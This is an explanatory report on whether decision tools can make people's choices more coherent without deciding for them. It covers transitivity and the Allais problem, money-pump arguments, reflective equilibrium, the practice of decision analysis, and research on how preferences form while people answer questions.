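# Whether decision tools can make people's choices more coherent without deciding for them

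## What decision tools do, and what it means for choices to be coherent

A decision tool is any procedure, document or program that helps someone choose. Examples include a weighted checklist, a leaflet on the risks of two treatments, the ranking software that organisations have used since the 1970s, and a conversation with an AI system. People who design such tools commonly want to help a person's choices fit together better and to keep those choices the person's own. People disagree about whether one tool can do both.

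*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a man, Mr. S., who has three job offers from the same university department. Job A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, job B an associate professorship at $5,500, and job C an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B because the higher rank outweighs a small difference in pay, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay between them outweighs rank. Each preference is sensible on its own, but together they form a circle, so whichever job he accepts, he would rather have another.

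A person's preferences or judgments are coherent when, taken together, they don't contradict each other or break a stated rule. Mr. S. breaks the rule of transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Decision theorists call such rules axioms.

Another axiom, independence, concerns choices that involve chance. Suppose Mr. S. prefers A to B, but a coin toss will decide whether the department has money for any post. On tails he gets nothing, whichever contract he has signed. Under independence, he should still prefer the contract for A, since the two gambles differ only in what happens on heads.

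Put like that, independence sounds hard to deny. The economist Maurice Allais found a case in 1953 where many people deny it in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version with one draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
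| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 and also L3 over L4. But the last column is the same within each pair, and without it L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so the two choices conflict with independence. People who make them can explain why. If they draw ticket 1 in L1, they lose $2,400 they could have had for sure, while in L3 they would probably have won nothing anyway. Some theorists keep the axiom and call the choices irrational, and others weaken the axiom. Still others redescribe the outcome as "$0 when I could have had $2,400 for sure", which removes the conflict. But redescription can remove any violation of any axiom, and then no choices could be called incoherent. So before a person or a program can call someone's choices incoherent, somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes count.

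A person can be undecided without being incoherent. Davidson and colleagues wonder whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. Someone with no answer has a gap in his preferences, and most decision theorists require only that he could fill such gaps without breaking the other rules.

### Why a cycle might matter

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose Mr. S. prefers job B to C, A to B, and C to A, and currently holds C. He pays the department head $25 to exchange C for B, then another $25 to exchange B for A. Because he prefers C to A, he pays again to return to C. He has followed his own preferences at every step, yet he ends up in the job he started with and has less money. The main objection is that someone who knows what offers are coming can refuse some of them.

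Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), accepts the objection against this version and builds another. Mr. S. holds A and knows in advance that he will get up to three offers, each open only if he has refused the one before. The first is to pay a small fee and keep A for good, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. Refusing all three would leave him with A for nothing. But he prefers C to A, so he can predict that he would accept the third offer. The second offer is then in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less the fee. If the fee is small enough, he prefers A less the fee, so his foresight leads him to pay for a job he already had.

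Few people will ever meet such a department head, so it is fair to ask how much this contrived loss matters. In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a more ordinary problem. Suppose a procedure compares options two at a time and drops the loser. If Mr. S. compares A with C first, he ends with B. If he starts with A and B, he ends with C, and if he starts with B and C, he ends with A. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons therefore chooses his job for him, and in a questionnaire that person is the designer.

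Cycles of this sort need not come from carelessness. Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount an informal experiment from 1954 in which a researcher named May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off; one was intelligent, very good looking and poor; one was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students made choices that formed a cycle, all in the same direction, which is the direction that results from choosing whichever candidate wins on more qualities. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence.

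A hiring rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky has the same effect. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise, so he treats candidates within three IQ points of each other as equal and picks the more experienced. He then prefers a candidate with a score of 115 and seven years' experience to one with 117 and three years, and prefers that candidate to one with 120 and no experience. But he also prefers the candidate with 120 to the one with 115, because their scores differ by more than three points. The rule is a reasonable response to a noisy test. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed simple lotteries to produce such cycles and found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference over them.

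A decision tool can easily avoid cycles by giving each option its own score and picking the highest, because numbers always fall into an order. But as Bar-Hillel and Margalit note, when a person's real preferences depend on comparing options directly, scoring the options separately can hide a cycle in those preferences. A consistent ranking from the tool is therefore poor evidence that the person's own preferences are consistent.

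Bar-Hillel and Margalit regard transitivity as a compelling requirement that other considerations sometimes outweigh, since removing a cycle can do more harm than leaving it. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) goes further and argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Gustafsson would say it always does. For anyone building a tool that flags cycles, this disagreement bears on whether a flag marks an error or only something worth a second look.

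### Coherent is not the same as right

Preferences can be coherent without being good or well informed. A man who ranks jobs strictly by how many subordinates he could humiliate has a transitive ranking. So does a man who puts job A first because he wrongly believes it is permanent. Davidson and colleagues stated that no particular values follow from formal rules, and they noted that mountains ordered by height also satisfy their definition of a rational ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls decision theory a "minimal account of rationality" because it leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

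Moral philosophers have a richer idea of what it is for a person's views to fit together. In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed, a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments, typically about particular cases, to each other until they agree. Suppose she believes that one must always keep a promise, but also judges that a driver was right to miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. She cannot keep both views unchanged. She might soften the principle or, less plausibly, change her mind about the driver, and the method does not fix in advance which she must revise. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, the version Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant psychology or economics. Nobody completes that task, but it serves as an ideal that actual reflection approaches.

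Reflective equilibrium demands more than checking for cycles, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting views are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports the objection that a set of beliefs might be coherent and still be fiction. If someone sincerely and calmly judges that killing at random is a moral duty, the standard method admits that judgment. Defenders reply that the result is justified by the process, in which people examine their judgments and often give them up. They also concede that someone with an unshakeable commitment to random killing may still hold it at the end, much as a scientist who will not give up creationism can follow the steps of research and reach absurd findings. The concession seems correct, and it limits what to expect of any tool that tests only for consistency. Such a tool can detect conflicts between a person's views,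 but it will find none if those views are all wrong in the same direction.

### How much of the decision a tool takes over

Decision tools differ more in how much of the work they leave to the person than in their technology. The table lists them in order, from those that leave the most work to those that leave the least.

| What the tool does | Example | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
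| Informs | A leaflet comparing surgery and radiotherapy for the same cancer | Weighing the outcomes and choosing |
| Structures | A checklist on which a job-seeker gives weights to pay, rank and location | Setting the weights and deciding whether to trust the total |
| Checks consistency | A program that presents jobs in pairs and flags a cycle | Deciding which answer to change, if any |
| Recommends | An online investment service that proposes a portfolio | Accepting or refusing |
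| Predicts what the person would choose | A program that estimates which treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted | Correcting the estimate, if the person is able to |
| Acts | A software agent that picks a flight and buys the ticket | Setting the goal beforehand and complaining afterwards |

Real products can fit more than one row of the table. A conversational AI system can cover all six in ten minutes, starting by summarizing three job offers and finishing by sending an acceptance letter, and the user may not notice when help with thinking became a recommendation. A tool's place in the table also doesn't measure how much it influences the outcome. A leaflet that omits one of the available treatments can shape a patient's choice more than a recommendation she feels free to ignore.

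How a person treats a tool's output matters as much as the tool itself. Deference means adopting a conclusion because the adviser gave it, rather than because one has judged the reasons for it. Suppose an adviser tells Mr. S. to take job B. He may take it because the adviser has a good record, or because he has heard the case for B (rank lasts, and the gap in pay will close within two years) and finds it convincing. He takes the same job either way, but the difference would show if the adviser called the next morning to say that the answer was now C. Mr. S. would switch if he had deferred, but if he had accepted the reasons for B, he would want to know what was wrong with them.

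Deference is often sensible. Hardly anyone checks the pharmacology behind a prescription, and it would be impractical for everyone to try. Deference also differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it, because a person can defer for good reasons and still watch for signs of error.

The harder cases for deference are contested matters, which are questions where informed people disagree about values and have no agreed test of the right answer. One example is whether a hospital with one free bed should give it to the younger patient or to the one who has waited longer. Learning more facts may narrow the disagreement, but two people who know all the same facts can still disagree. Whether a bridge will carry a given load is not contested in this sense, even when two engineers disagree about it, because they agree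 on what would settle the question.

Coherence does not settle such questions either. Two people can each search conscientiously for reflective equilibrium and arrive at conflicting principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends going back over their steps to see where they diverged and whether one of them made a worse decision there. Sometimes neither did, and Scanlon then concludes that both views are equally justified, a position called pluralism. That may be true, but it does not help the person allocating the bed.

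### Three questions and five views

The dispute over decision tools centres on three questions. Can a tool make choices more coherent without favouring some values over others? Who should decide, especially when the matter is contested? Do people still decide for themselves once they have a capable adviser?

Many decision analysts hold that a tool can check a person's answers for consistency and leave the values entirely to that person. Critics argue that making choices coherent already decides part of the matter, because a cycle like Mr. S.'s can be repaired in more than one way and logic alone cannot determine which repair to choose. A third group cares less about keeping the tool neutral and argues that when an adviser reliably judges better than the person does, the reasonable thing is to follow it. Defenders of the Socratic approach want advisers to ask questions and expose inconsistencies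 but give no verdict, so that people reach their own conclusions. Others hold that contested public matters should be decided by the people who must live with the result, through procedures they can accept, however good the available advice may be.

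## The view that a tool can check consistency and leave the values to the person

On the instrument view, a decision tool is much like a calculator. The person supplies her beliefs and values, and the tool works out what follows from them. If she dislikes the result, she can look again at what she put in.

*Decision Theory Made Relevant* (Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony, 2018) gives the example of a householder deciding whether to insure against hurricanes. The standard advice in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate it, she rates how good or bad each outcome would be for her (its utility), multiplies each rating by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. If the chance of a hurricane is 1%, she should insure as long as the utility she would lose by paying the premium for nothing is less than about 1% of the utility she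 would lose by going uncompensated after a hurricane. Weather records can supply the probability, but only she can judge how much worse ruin would be than a wasted premium. The calculation works with whatever answer she gives.

### From Savage to decision analysis

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) wrote that he would use his axioms mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He compared them to the rules of logic, which can reveal contradictions among a person's beliefs without determining what the person should believe. When he noticed a cycle among three of his preferences, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed a contradiction in his beliefs, and he found it easy to reverse one of them. He also admitted that if someone understood the axioms and still preferred to follow her own taste, he had no argument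 to refute her.

Savage soon had to check his own decisions for consistency. Allais put two choices to him over lunch at a Paris conference in 1952, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020). The choices had the same form as lotteries L1 to L4 above, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million in the version Savage later printed. Like many people, he took the certain money in the first choice and the chance of the bigger prize in the second, which broke an axiom of his own theory.

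Afterwards he laid the gambles out by ticket number and set aside the 89 tickets on which his choice made no difference. On the other eleven, both choices were between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain sum, so he kept his answer to Allais's first question and reversed his answer to the other. He compared his mistake to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the extra seems small, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

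Savage looked at the gambles in a new way, found out what he wanted on those eleven tickets, and built his final preference from that. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he did not deduce from the axiom what he ought to prefer. He used the axiom to find the conflict in his choices and his own taste to resolve it. Someone with more appetite for risk could have followed the same steps and reversed the other answer instead. This may be the best case for the instrument view, although Savage said that he still felt drawn to his original choices.

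The mathematician Howard Raiffa helped turn this private discipline into a service for other people. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls how he and his Harvard colleague Robert Schlaifer collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. They learned to ask each question in two ways, warning the experts that their answers would conflict and telling them to treat each conflict as a reason to think harder about what they knew. The experts also turned out to be overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true figure half the time did so only about a third of the time.

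Ronald Howard of Stanford named the new practice decision analysis in a 1966 paper. In *Decision Analysis*, Howard (1988) describes it as a conversation between the decision maker and an analyst. One of its tools is the clarity test, which requires people to define an event precisely enough that anyone could later tell whether it had happened. For example, they would have to replace "sales go well" with something like "we sell 10,000 units by December."

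Gilboa and colleagues also describe decision theory as a dialogue and argue that the theorist's authority in it should vary with the problem. A manager who wants to assign 12 salespeople to 12 territories at the lowest travel cost faces about 479 million possible assignments. Once she supplies 144 cost estimates, software can find the best assignment, and her hunch about the answer no longer matters, but only because she has already chosen the goal.

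A fund manager feels like buying a certain share, but nobody can tell her the probability that it will rise. The theorist can still work out what she would have to believe about the market for the purchase to make sense, and she then decides whether she believes it. In a third dialogue, a Facebook executive is considering whether to buy Instagram but cannot state his goal or list the scenarios, so he and the theorist have to choose the model together. The theorist offers versions with ranges of probabilities, with no probabilities, or with comparisons to past cases instead of scenarios, and the executive accepts only reasoning he is comfortable with.

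### A weighted-value model, step by step

Much practical decision analysis compares options that are better in some ways and worse in others, with no gambles involved. Suppose a job-seeker other than Mr. S. has two offers. Job A pays $56,000 with 16 days' leave, and job B pays $50,000 with 26 days. An analyst scores pay and leave from 0 to 100. For pay, $40,000 scores 0 and $60,000 scores 100. For leave, 10 days scores 0 and 30 days scores 100. On each scale, equal steps count equally.

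| | Pay | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 | 30 |
| Job B | 50 | 80 |

Let w be the weight on pay, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for free time. The total for each job is then:

- Job A: 80w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 50w
- Job B: 50w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 30w

Job A comes out ahead when 30 + 50w is greater than 80 − 30w, which means when w is greater than 0.625.

The tool can report the threshold and leave the job-seeker to decide which side of it she is on. It can also put the threshold in more familiar terms. Job A offers $6,000 more in pay and job B offers ten more days of leave, so A is the better choice only if she values a day of leave at less than $600. She may be sure whether she does, even if she has no idea what her "weight on pay" is.

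If she does want to state a weight, the obvious question, how important pay is to her compared with free time, is a bad one. It doesn't specify how much pay and free time are at stake, and her answer ought to depend on that. Suppose she says they matter equally, so w is 0.5. Job B wins by 65 to 55. Now suppose the designer had set the pay scale to fit the two offers, so that $50,000 scores 0 and $56,000 scores 100. With the same equal weights, job A wins by 65 to 40. The designer has reversed the result by changing the scale, though the jobs and her opinions are the same.

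Swing weighting avoids this problem by asking about definite changes. The analyst asks the job-seeker to imagine a job at the bottom of both scales, with $40,000 and 10 days' leave, and to say whether she would rather move the pay to the top ($60,000) or the leave (30 days). She picks pay, and the analyst gives that swing 100 points. He then asks how many points the swing in leave is worth, and she says 80. Dividing each number by the total of 180 gives weights of about 0.56 and 0.44, and job B wins by roughly 63 to 58. With the narrower pay scale, the analyst would have asked about a swing of only $6,000. The job-seeker would have given it fewer points, and as long as her answers were consistent, job B would still have won.

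Her answers also imply that she values a day's leave at $800. If she said earlier that she would give up a day for $300, the two figures conflict, and the tool can show her both side by side without having to choose between them.

Adding up scores is legitimate only if the value of extra pay doesn't depend on how much leave comes with it, and vice versa. Raiffa worked on such conditions in the 1960s, in a RAND Corporation report on decisions with several objectives. A person who wants long holidays only if she can afford to travel violates the condition and needs a more complicated model. A tool should check for this before adding up any scores.

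Sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the inputs can move before the answer changes, can settle disputes among people who never agree on the inputs. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. Over 11 months the board repeatedly refused to change the design. Phillips built a model with the managing director and his team, and it favoured a new design. When board members disputed its probabilities and financial figures, the analysts put in the members' own numbers. The old design came out ahead only if three figures changed together, and no member believed all three changes. The board approved the new design at that meeting.

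Phillips has worked as an analyst for more than 50 years, and his rule for colleagues is "Never, ever tell the client what to do". He says the client owns both the problem and the solution, and the model lets the client try out assumptions without committing to them. He recalls Robb Wilmot, head of the computer company ICL, who had £200 million to allocate and spent a session changing one judgment after another in a finished model. Wilmot suddenly told him to close the computer, saying he now knew what to do. Phillips never found out what Wilmot decided, and he doesn't think it matters.

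### Gilboa's test of rationality

Gilboa (2011), in *Problems in Decision Theory*, gives the person the last word on the axioms as well as on values. He defines a way of behaving as rational for someone if she does not wish to change it when a theorist shows her an analysis of it that contains no new facts. A gambler who regrets a bet because her horse lost may have been rational, since her loss is a new fact. But if she has cyclic preferences and wants to change them when a theorist points out the cycle, they were irrational for her.

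Unlike a fixed list of axioms, this test seems to keep authority with the person. The theorist may not introduce new information, so the person isn't deferring to someone who knows more about horses or hurricanes. If the person understands the analysis and is unmoved, Gilboa counts that as a failure of the theory, which then needs changing to be useful to them. He wants theorists to use the test to decide when to teach their axioms and when to revise them. Which axioms pass is an empirical question that researchers have since studied in experiments, and the answer may differ between professions or cultures.

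That also partly answers a complaint from the statistician Glenn Shafer. Savage's defenders commonly held that his argument did not depend on how often people broke his axioms. Shafer replied in *Savage Revisited* (1986) that the argument relies heavily on assumptions about people that research has refuted. Gilboa agrees that facts about people matter, but he means facts about what they accept on reflection.

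Gilboa points out an odd consequence of his test. Suppose two people make the same choices in Allais's problem, and a theorist explains the independence axiom to both. One follows the explanation and wants to change her answer. The other doesn't understand it and keeps his. By Gilboa's definition, the first was irrational and the second was rational. He accepts this because he uses "rational" to identify behaviour that explanation will not change, not to praise cleverness.

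A more serious difficulty is that people can change their answers for bad reasons. Someone who gives up a preference in deference to a theorist, because he is a professor and sounds certain, can look just like someone who has seen her own mistake. Dietrich and colleagues note that Gilboa, unlike Savage, never describes the reasoning that is supposed to lead from the explanation to the new preference. A well-designed tool would therefore ask people whether they want to change an answer and why.

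Gilboa and other co-authors later distinguished two kinds of rationality. A decision is objectively rational if the person making it could convince any reasonable person that it is right, and subjectively rational if nobody could convince her that it is wrong. Objective rationality usually leaves several options open, and the person has to choose among them on grounds that others may not share. On the instrument view, a tool should leave those choices to her.

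### Objections from practice, and the replies

Many people cannot state the probabilities that a model requires, a worry Gilboa shares. A strict follower of Savage who is asked how likely it is that the American president six years from now will be a Democrat must give a single figure, such as 37% or 62%, and may not answer "somewhere between 40% and 60%". Gilboa reports that some theorists think inventing such a figure is less rational than admitting that one has no basis for it. Decision analysts mainly respond either by using models that accept ranges or by asking what a person would have to believe for her choice to be right.

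Rex Brown practised decision analysis for about 50 years. In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (2012), he describes having to choose in 1989, at the age of 55, between replacing an arthritic hip at once and waiting about ten years. His surgeon advised him to wait. Brown rated life after successful surgery at 90, life with a second operation at 50, and waiting at 60. With a 40% chance of a second operation, surgery scores 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, compared with 60 for waiting. Elsewhere in the essay he puts that chance at 18%, but the choice is the same because surgery scores higher at any chance below 75%.

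The surgeon conceded that he had underplayed some considerations and agreed to operate. Two months later Brown went to a high-impact aerobics class, against medical advice he had fully accepted, and dislodged the new hip. He still limped twenty years later. He blames wishful thinking about how careful he would be. The calculation was sound, but no consistency check would have caught that error, because his optimism about himself did not contradict anything else he had entered in the model.

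Values are often harder to state than probabilities, and Gilboa and colleagues doubt that everyone can sum up income, satisfaction and prestige in one number. Brown replies that many choices require much less than this. He compared two options for his hip by giving each consideration one, two or three pluses or minuses. He and a colleague found that middle-school pupils could compare options without numbers by moving weights along a balance beam. Some critics go further and say that people construct their values during the questioning. Brown answers that the values only need to exist at the moment of choice, wherever they came from.

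A tool that weighs options can't pick the best one if it is missing from the list. Raiffa admits that his 1968 textbook neglected how to identify a problem, specify objectives and generate alternatives, because the mathematics had captivated him. He and two colleagues tried to make up for this in a later book for general readers. Analysts now often start from a client's objectives and ask what else might achieve them. Phillips describes a company where the marketers loved a proposed product but the accountants thought it too expensive to develop. The facilitator challenged them to find a way to meet both concerns, and after many rounds with the model they agreed to share the costs and profits with an outside firm. This partly answers the objection. A model can make a gap in the list more visible, but someone still has to think of the option that fills it.

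The most awkward objection is that people in charge tend to ignore the analyses. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried to introduce decision analysis at Israel's foreign ministry in the 1970s and told Brown that the attempt was an "abject failure". Harvard Business School, where Raiffa and Schlaifer had taught the method, had dropped it by the 1990s. *Summary of Decision Analysis Applications in the Operations Research Literature, 1990−2001* (Keefer, Kirkwood and Corner, 2002) compiles published applications, but Brown had seen no documentation of whether such work affected what the decision makers did. Brown writes that his own quantitative analyses seldom changed a decision and mostly provided reassurance or justification.

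Clients sometimes had good reason to ignore a decision model's recommendation. In 1961 Brown used a Stanley Tools vice-president's economic criteria to advise him to put a regional headquarters in southern Germany. The vice-president chose Geneva, which had an international school for his children. The recommendation followed correctly from the values he had stated, but he had left out his children's schooling, which decided the matter.

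After such experiences Brown gave up the idea that one model should dictate a choice. He recommends judging the same question in several ways, including by intuition, and then reconciling the answers. He also recommends building a model after making a decision, to check it. For example, Katie, a 13-year-old neighbour, wanted to turn down a science-oriented school against her parents' advice. A simple model based on her own judgments, including her lack of interest in science and two extra hours of travel a day, supported her decision. Her parents went through the model and accepted her decision. A model built afterwards is a weaker test, since its builder can adjust the inputs until it gives the desired answer. But this one did show Katie's parents which of her judgments they would have to dispute.

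Brown found the reasoning most useful in his own life when he did it without numbers. At 77 he had lost about a pound a month for ten months, and his doctor advised watchful waiting. Brown reasoned that such steady weight loss would be surprising if he were healthy but not at all surprising if he had cancer, which was already more likely at his age. He asked for tests, and they found pancreatic cancer early enough for a successful operation. This is a single case, told by the man who benefited, but it fits what he heard from colleagues who left academia for positions of power. They never used the formal method, they said, but the training had helped them.

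Brown also accepts that a tool that leaves values entirely to the person can favour a harmful choice. One of his adolescent students was deciding whether to become a drug dealer. The boy wanted to get rich fast and did not care whose lives he ruined. Given those values and his beliefs about the facts, the analysis favoured dealing drugs. Brown doesn't consider this a fault in the method, since its purpose was to show the boy what his own judgments implied.

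## The view that making choices coherent already decides part of the matter

Mr. S. still has to pick a job. He prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C, which pays best, to A. Reversing any one of these preferences makes them coherent, but each reversal puts a different job first. The last column of the table gives values that would fit each result.

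| Preference he reverses | New order | What rank might be worth to him |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A | $600 a year for the step from assistant to associate professor, $300 for the step from associate to full |
| B over C | C, A, B | $300 for the step to associate, $600 for the step to full |
| C over A | A, B, C | $600 for each step |

All three orders are coherent, and each takes only one change, so a rule of changing as little as possible doesn't favor any of them. Yet every job comes first under one repair and last under another. Critics of the instrument view start from cases like this. They accept that a tool can find the conflict, but they deny that removing it is like correcting a sum, because a sum has one right answer, while the choice of repair here also decides which job comes first.

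A tool could ask Mr. S. which preference he holds least firmly and reverse that one. The question is sensible, but someone has added the rule that weak preferences should give way to strong ones, which is not part of transitivity.

Arguments leave people the same freedom. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is acceptable to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third. If Giovanni gives up his belief about buying suits, he may owe strangers a large part of his income. If he gives up his belief that the cases are alike, he can go on as before, though he ought to be able to say what the difference is. He could also consistently decide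 that it is fine to let the child drown. A valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion, so people who dislike the conclusion can still drop a premise.

### Where reflection ends depends on where it starts

Longer reflection might single out one repair, and Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is the obvious way to try it. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns the method into a formal model that a computer can run.

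The model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences, along with the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts, and they may contain conflicts she hasn't noticed. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

- Account: how closely the implications of the theory match her commitments.
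- Systematicity: how much follows from how few principles.
- Faithfulness: how many of her initial commitments survive.

The overall score is a weighted sum, in which the three weights add up to one:

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

The computer first finds the theory that scores best with her initial commitments. It then finds the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that the score never falls.

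The result depends on a person's initial commitments and on the weights given to systematicity and faithfulness, and the process itself determines neither. Faithfulness measures how far she has moved from her initial commitments, so the best end state is defined only relative to them. Two people who start with different commitments can therefore both follow the method perfectly and reach different results. The weights matter when, for example, someone believes that one must always save the greatest number of lives, but also that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that will kill five others. More weight on systematicity will tend to favour the simple principle, while more weight on faithfulness will tend to protect whatever she started with, however untidy.

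A designer can at least test how much the weights matter. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several settings of the weights yield the same best end states, every setting between them does too. The test works like decision analysts' sensitivity analysis, and when the best end states stay the same, nobody needs to argue about the exact weights.

Other researchers have used similar models to study whether people who start with different views would come to agree. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found in simulations that reflective equilibrium increases agreement without leading everyone to a single result, and concluded that the method can justify more than one view. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but the community rarely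 settled on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how individuals deliberated. These results are compatible because a group's views can move closer together and still differ. Real people may agree more or less often than the simulated ones, but the simulations make it hard to argue that the method itself forces agreement.

### Values that form during the questioning

So far this report has treated Mr. S.'s three preferences as if they existed before anybody asked about them. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) reviews evidence that this is often false. He begins with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks preferences are often like the third umpire's pitches, because people form them while answering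 the question.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the best-known experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Gamblers considered pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

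Both bets gain nine chips on average. The gamblers first chose between them and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose between bets, they focus more on the chance of winning. The two questions ought to reveal the same preference, but each draws attention to a different feature of the bets.

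The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate this result by listing 13 possible flaws in the earlier experiments and designing new experiments without them. The reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to give consistent answers when inconsistency costs them money. But that doesn't show whether someone who said she preferred the safer bet and priced the long shot higher should have changed her choice or her price.

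A program that looks only for cycles would miss most of these conflicts. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to compare each bet with a fixed sum of money as well as with the other bet. Only 10% of the reversals came from cyclic preferences, and the rest came from the difference between choosing and pricing, mostly because people priced the long shot above sums they preferred to it. The researchers called this "overpricing", but they did not mean that the choices were the true preferences and the prices were mistakes.

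The same thing happens with public decisions. In another study that Slovic reports, people considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

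This result is awkward for decision analysts, because swing weighting and similar methods rely on fill-in questions. A transport department would conclude that people wanted the cheaper programme if it asked such questions, but the more expensive one if it asked them to choose. Raiffa's remedy was to ask both ways and make people think about the conflict. That is better than asking once, but the respondent still has to give up either her choice or her trade-off, and she can't work out which from the two answers alone.

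Slovic still supports using structured methods. He, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory criticised surveys that ask people how much they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up the air. In one experiment, 41% of respondents chose better air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade. The three recommended a more elaborate method related to the weighted-value model, and they wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". An analyst who helps to form someone's values has to be able to defend the result, much as an architect has to be able to defend a building.

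Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent, the practice of explaining the options to a patient and letting her choose. If patients form preferences as they hear the options, a doctor who explains the options helps form those preferences, whether he means to or not. MacLean thinks the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but offers no simple rule for how.

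Brown replies that values only need to exist at the moment of choice. This answers the complaint that an analyst has nothing to measure, but not the worry that another analyst, with equally reasonable questions, would have produced different values and a different choice. How serious that worry is depends on the decision. Slovic's claim concerns options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers and surgical treatments. Someone who has been a vegetarian for thirty years probably won't order steak because they were asked for prices in a questionnaire, but people seldom need a decision tool for a choice like that.

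### Purified preferences

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and hope to find a consistent set of preferences underneath them. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that in many cases no such consistent preferences exist.

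One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back, and their median was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. Economists can explain the gap by saying that losing something hurts more than failing to gain it, but this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Allais's problem is similar, because expected utility theory rules out the common pair of answers but allows both the cautious pair and the adventurous pair.

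Infante and colleagues test the idea of purification with a thought experiment. Joe eats in a cafeteria, where he takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. The manager wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's real preference, so she imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. Suppose SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts don't settle which is better for him overall. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. If a theorist insists that he must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner can make one up, but it would hardly be a preference that Joe had all along.

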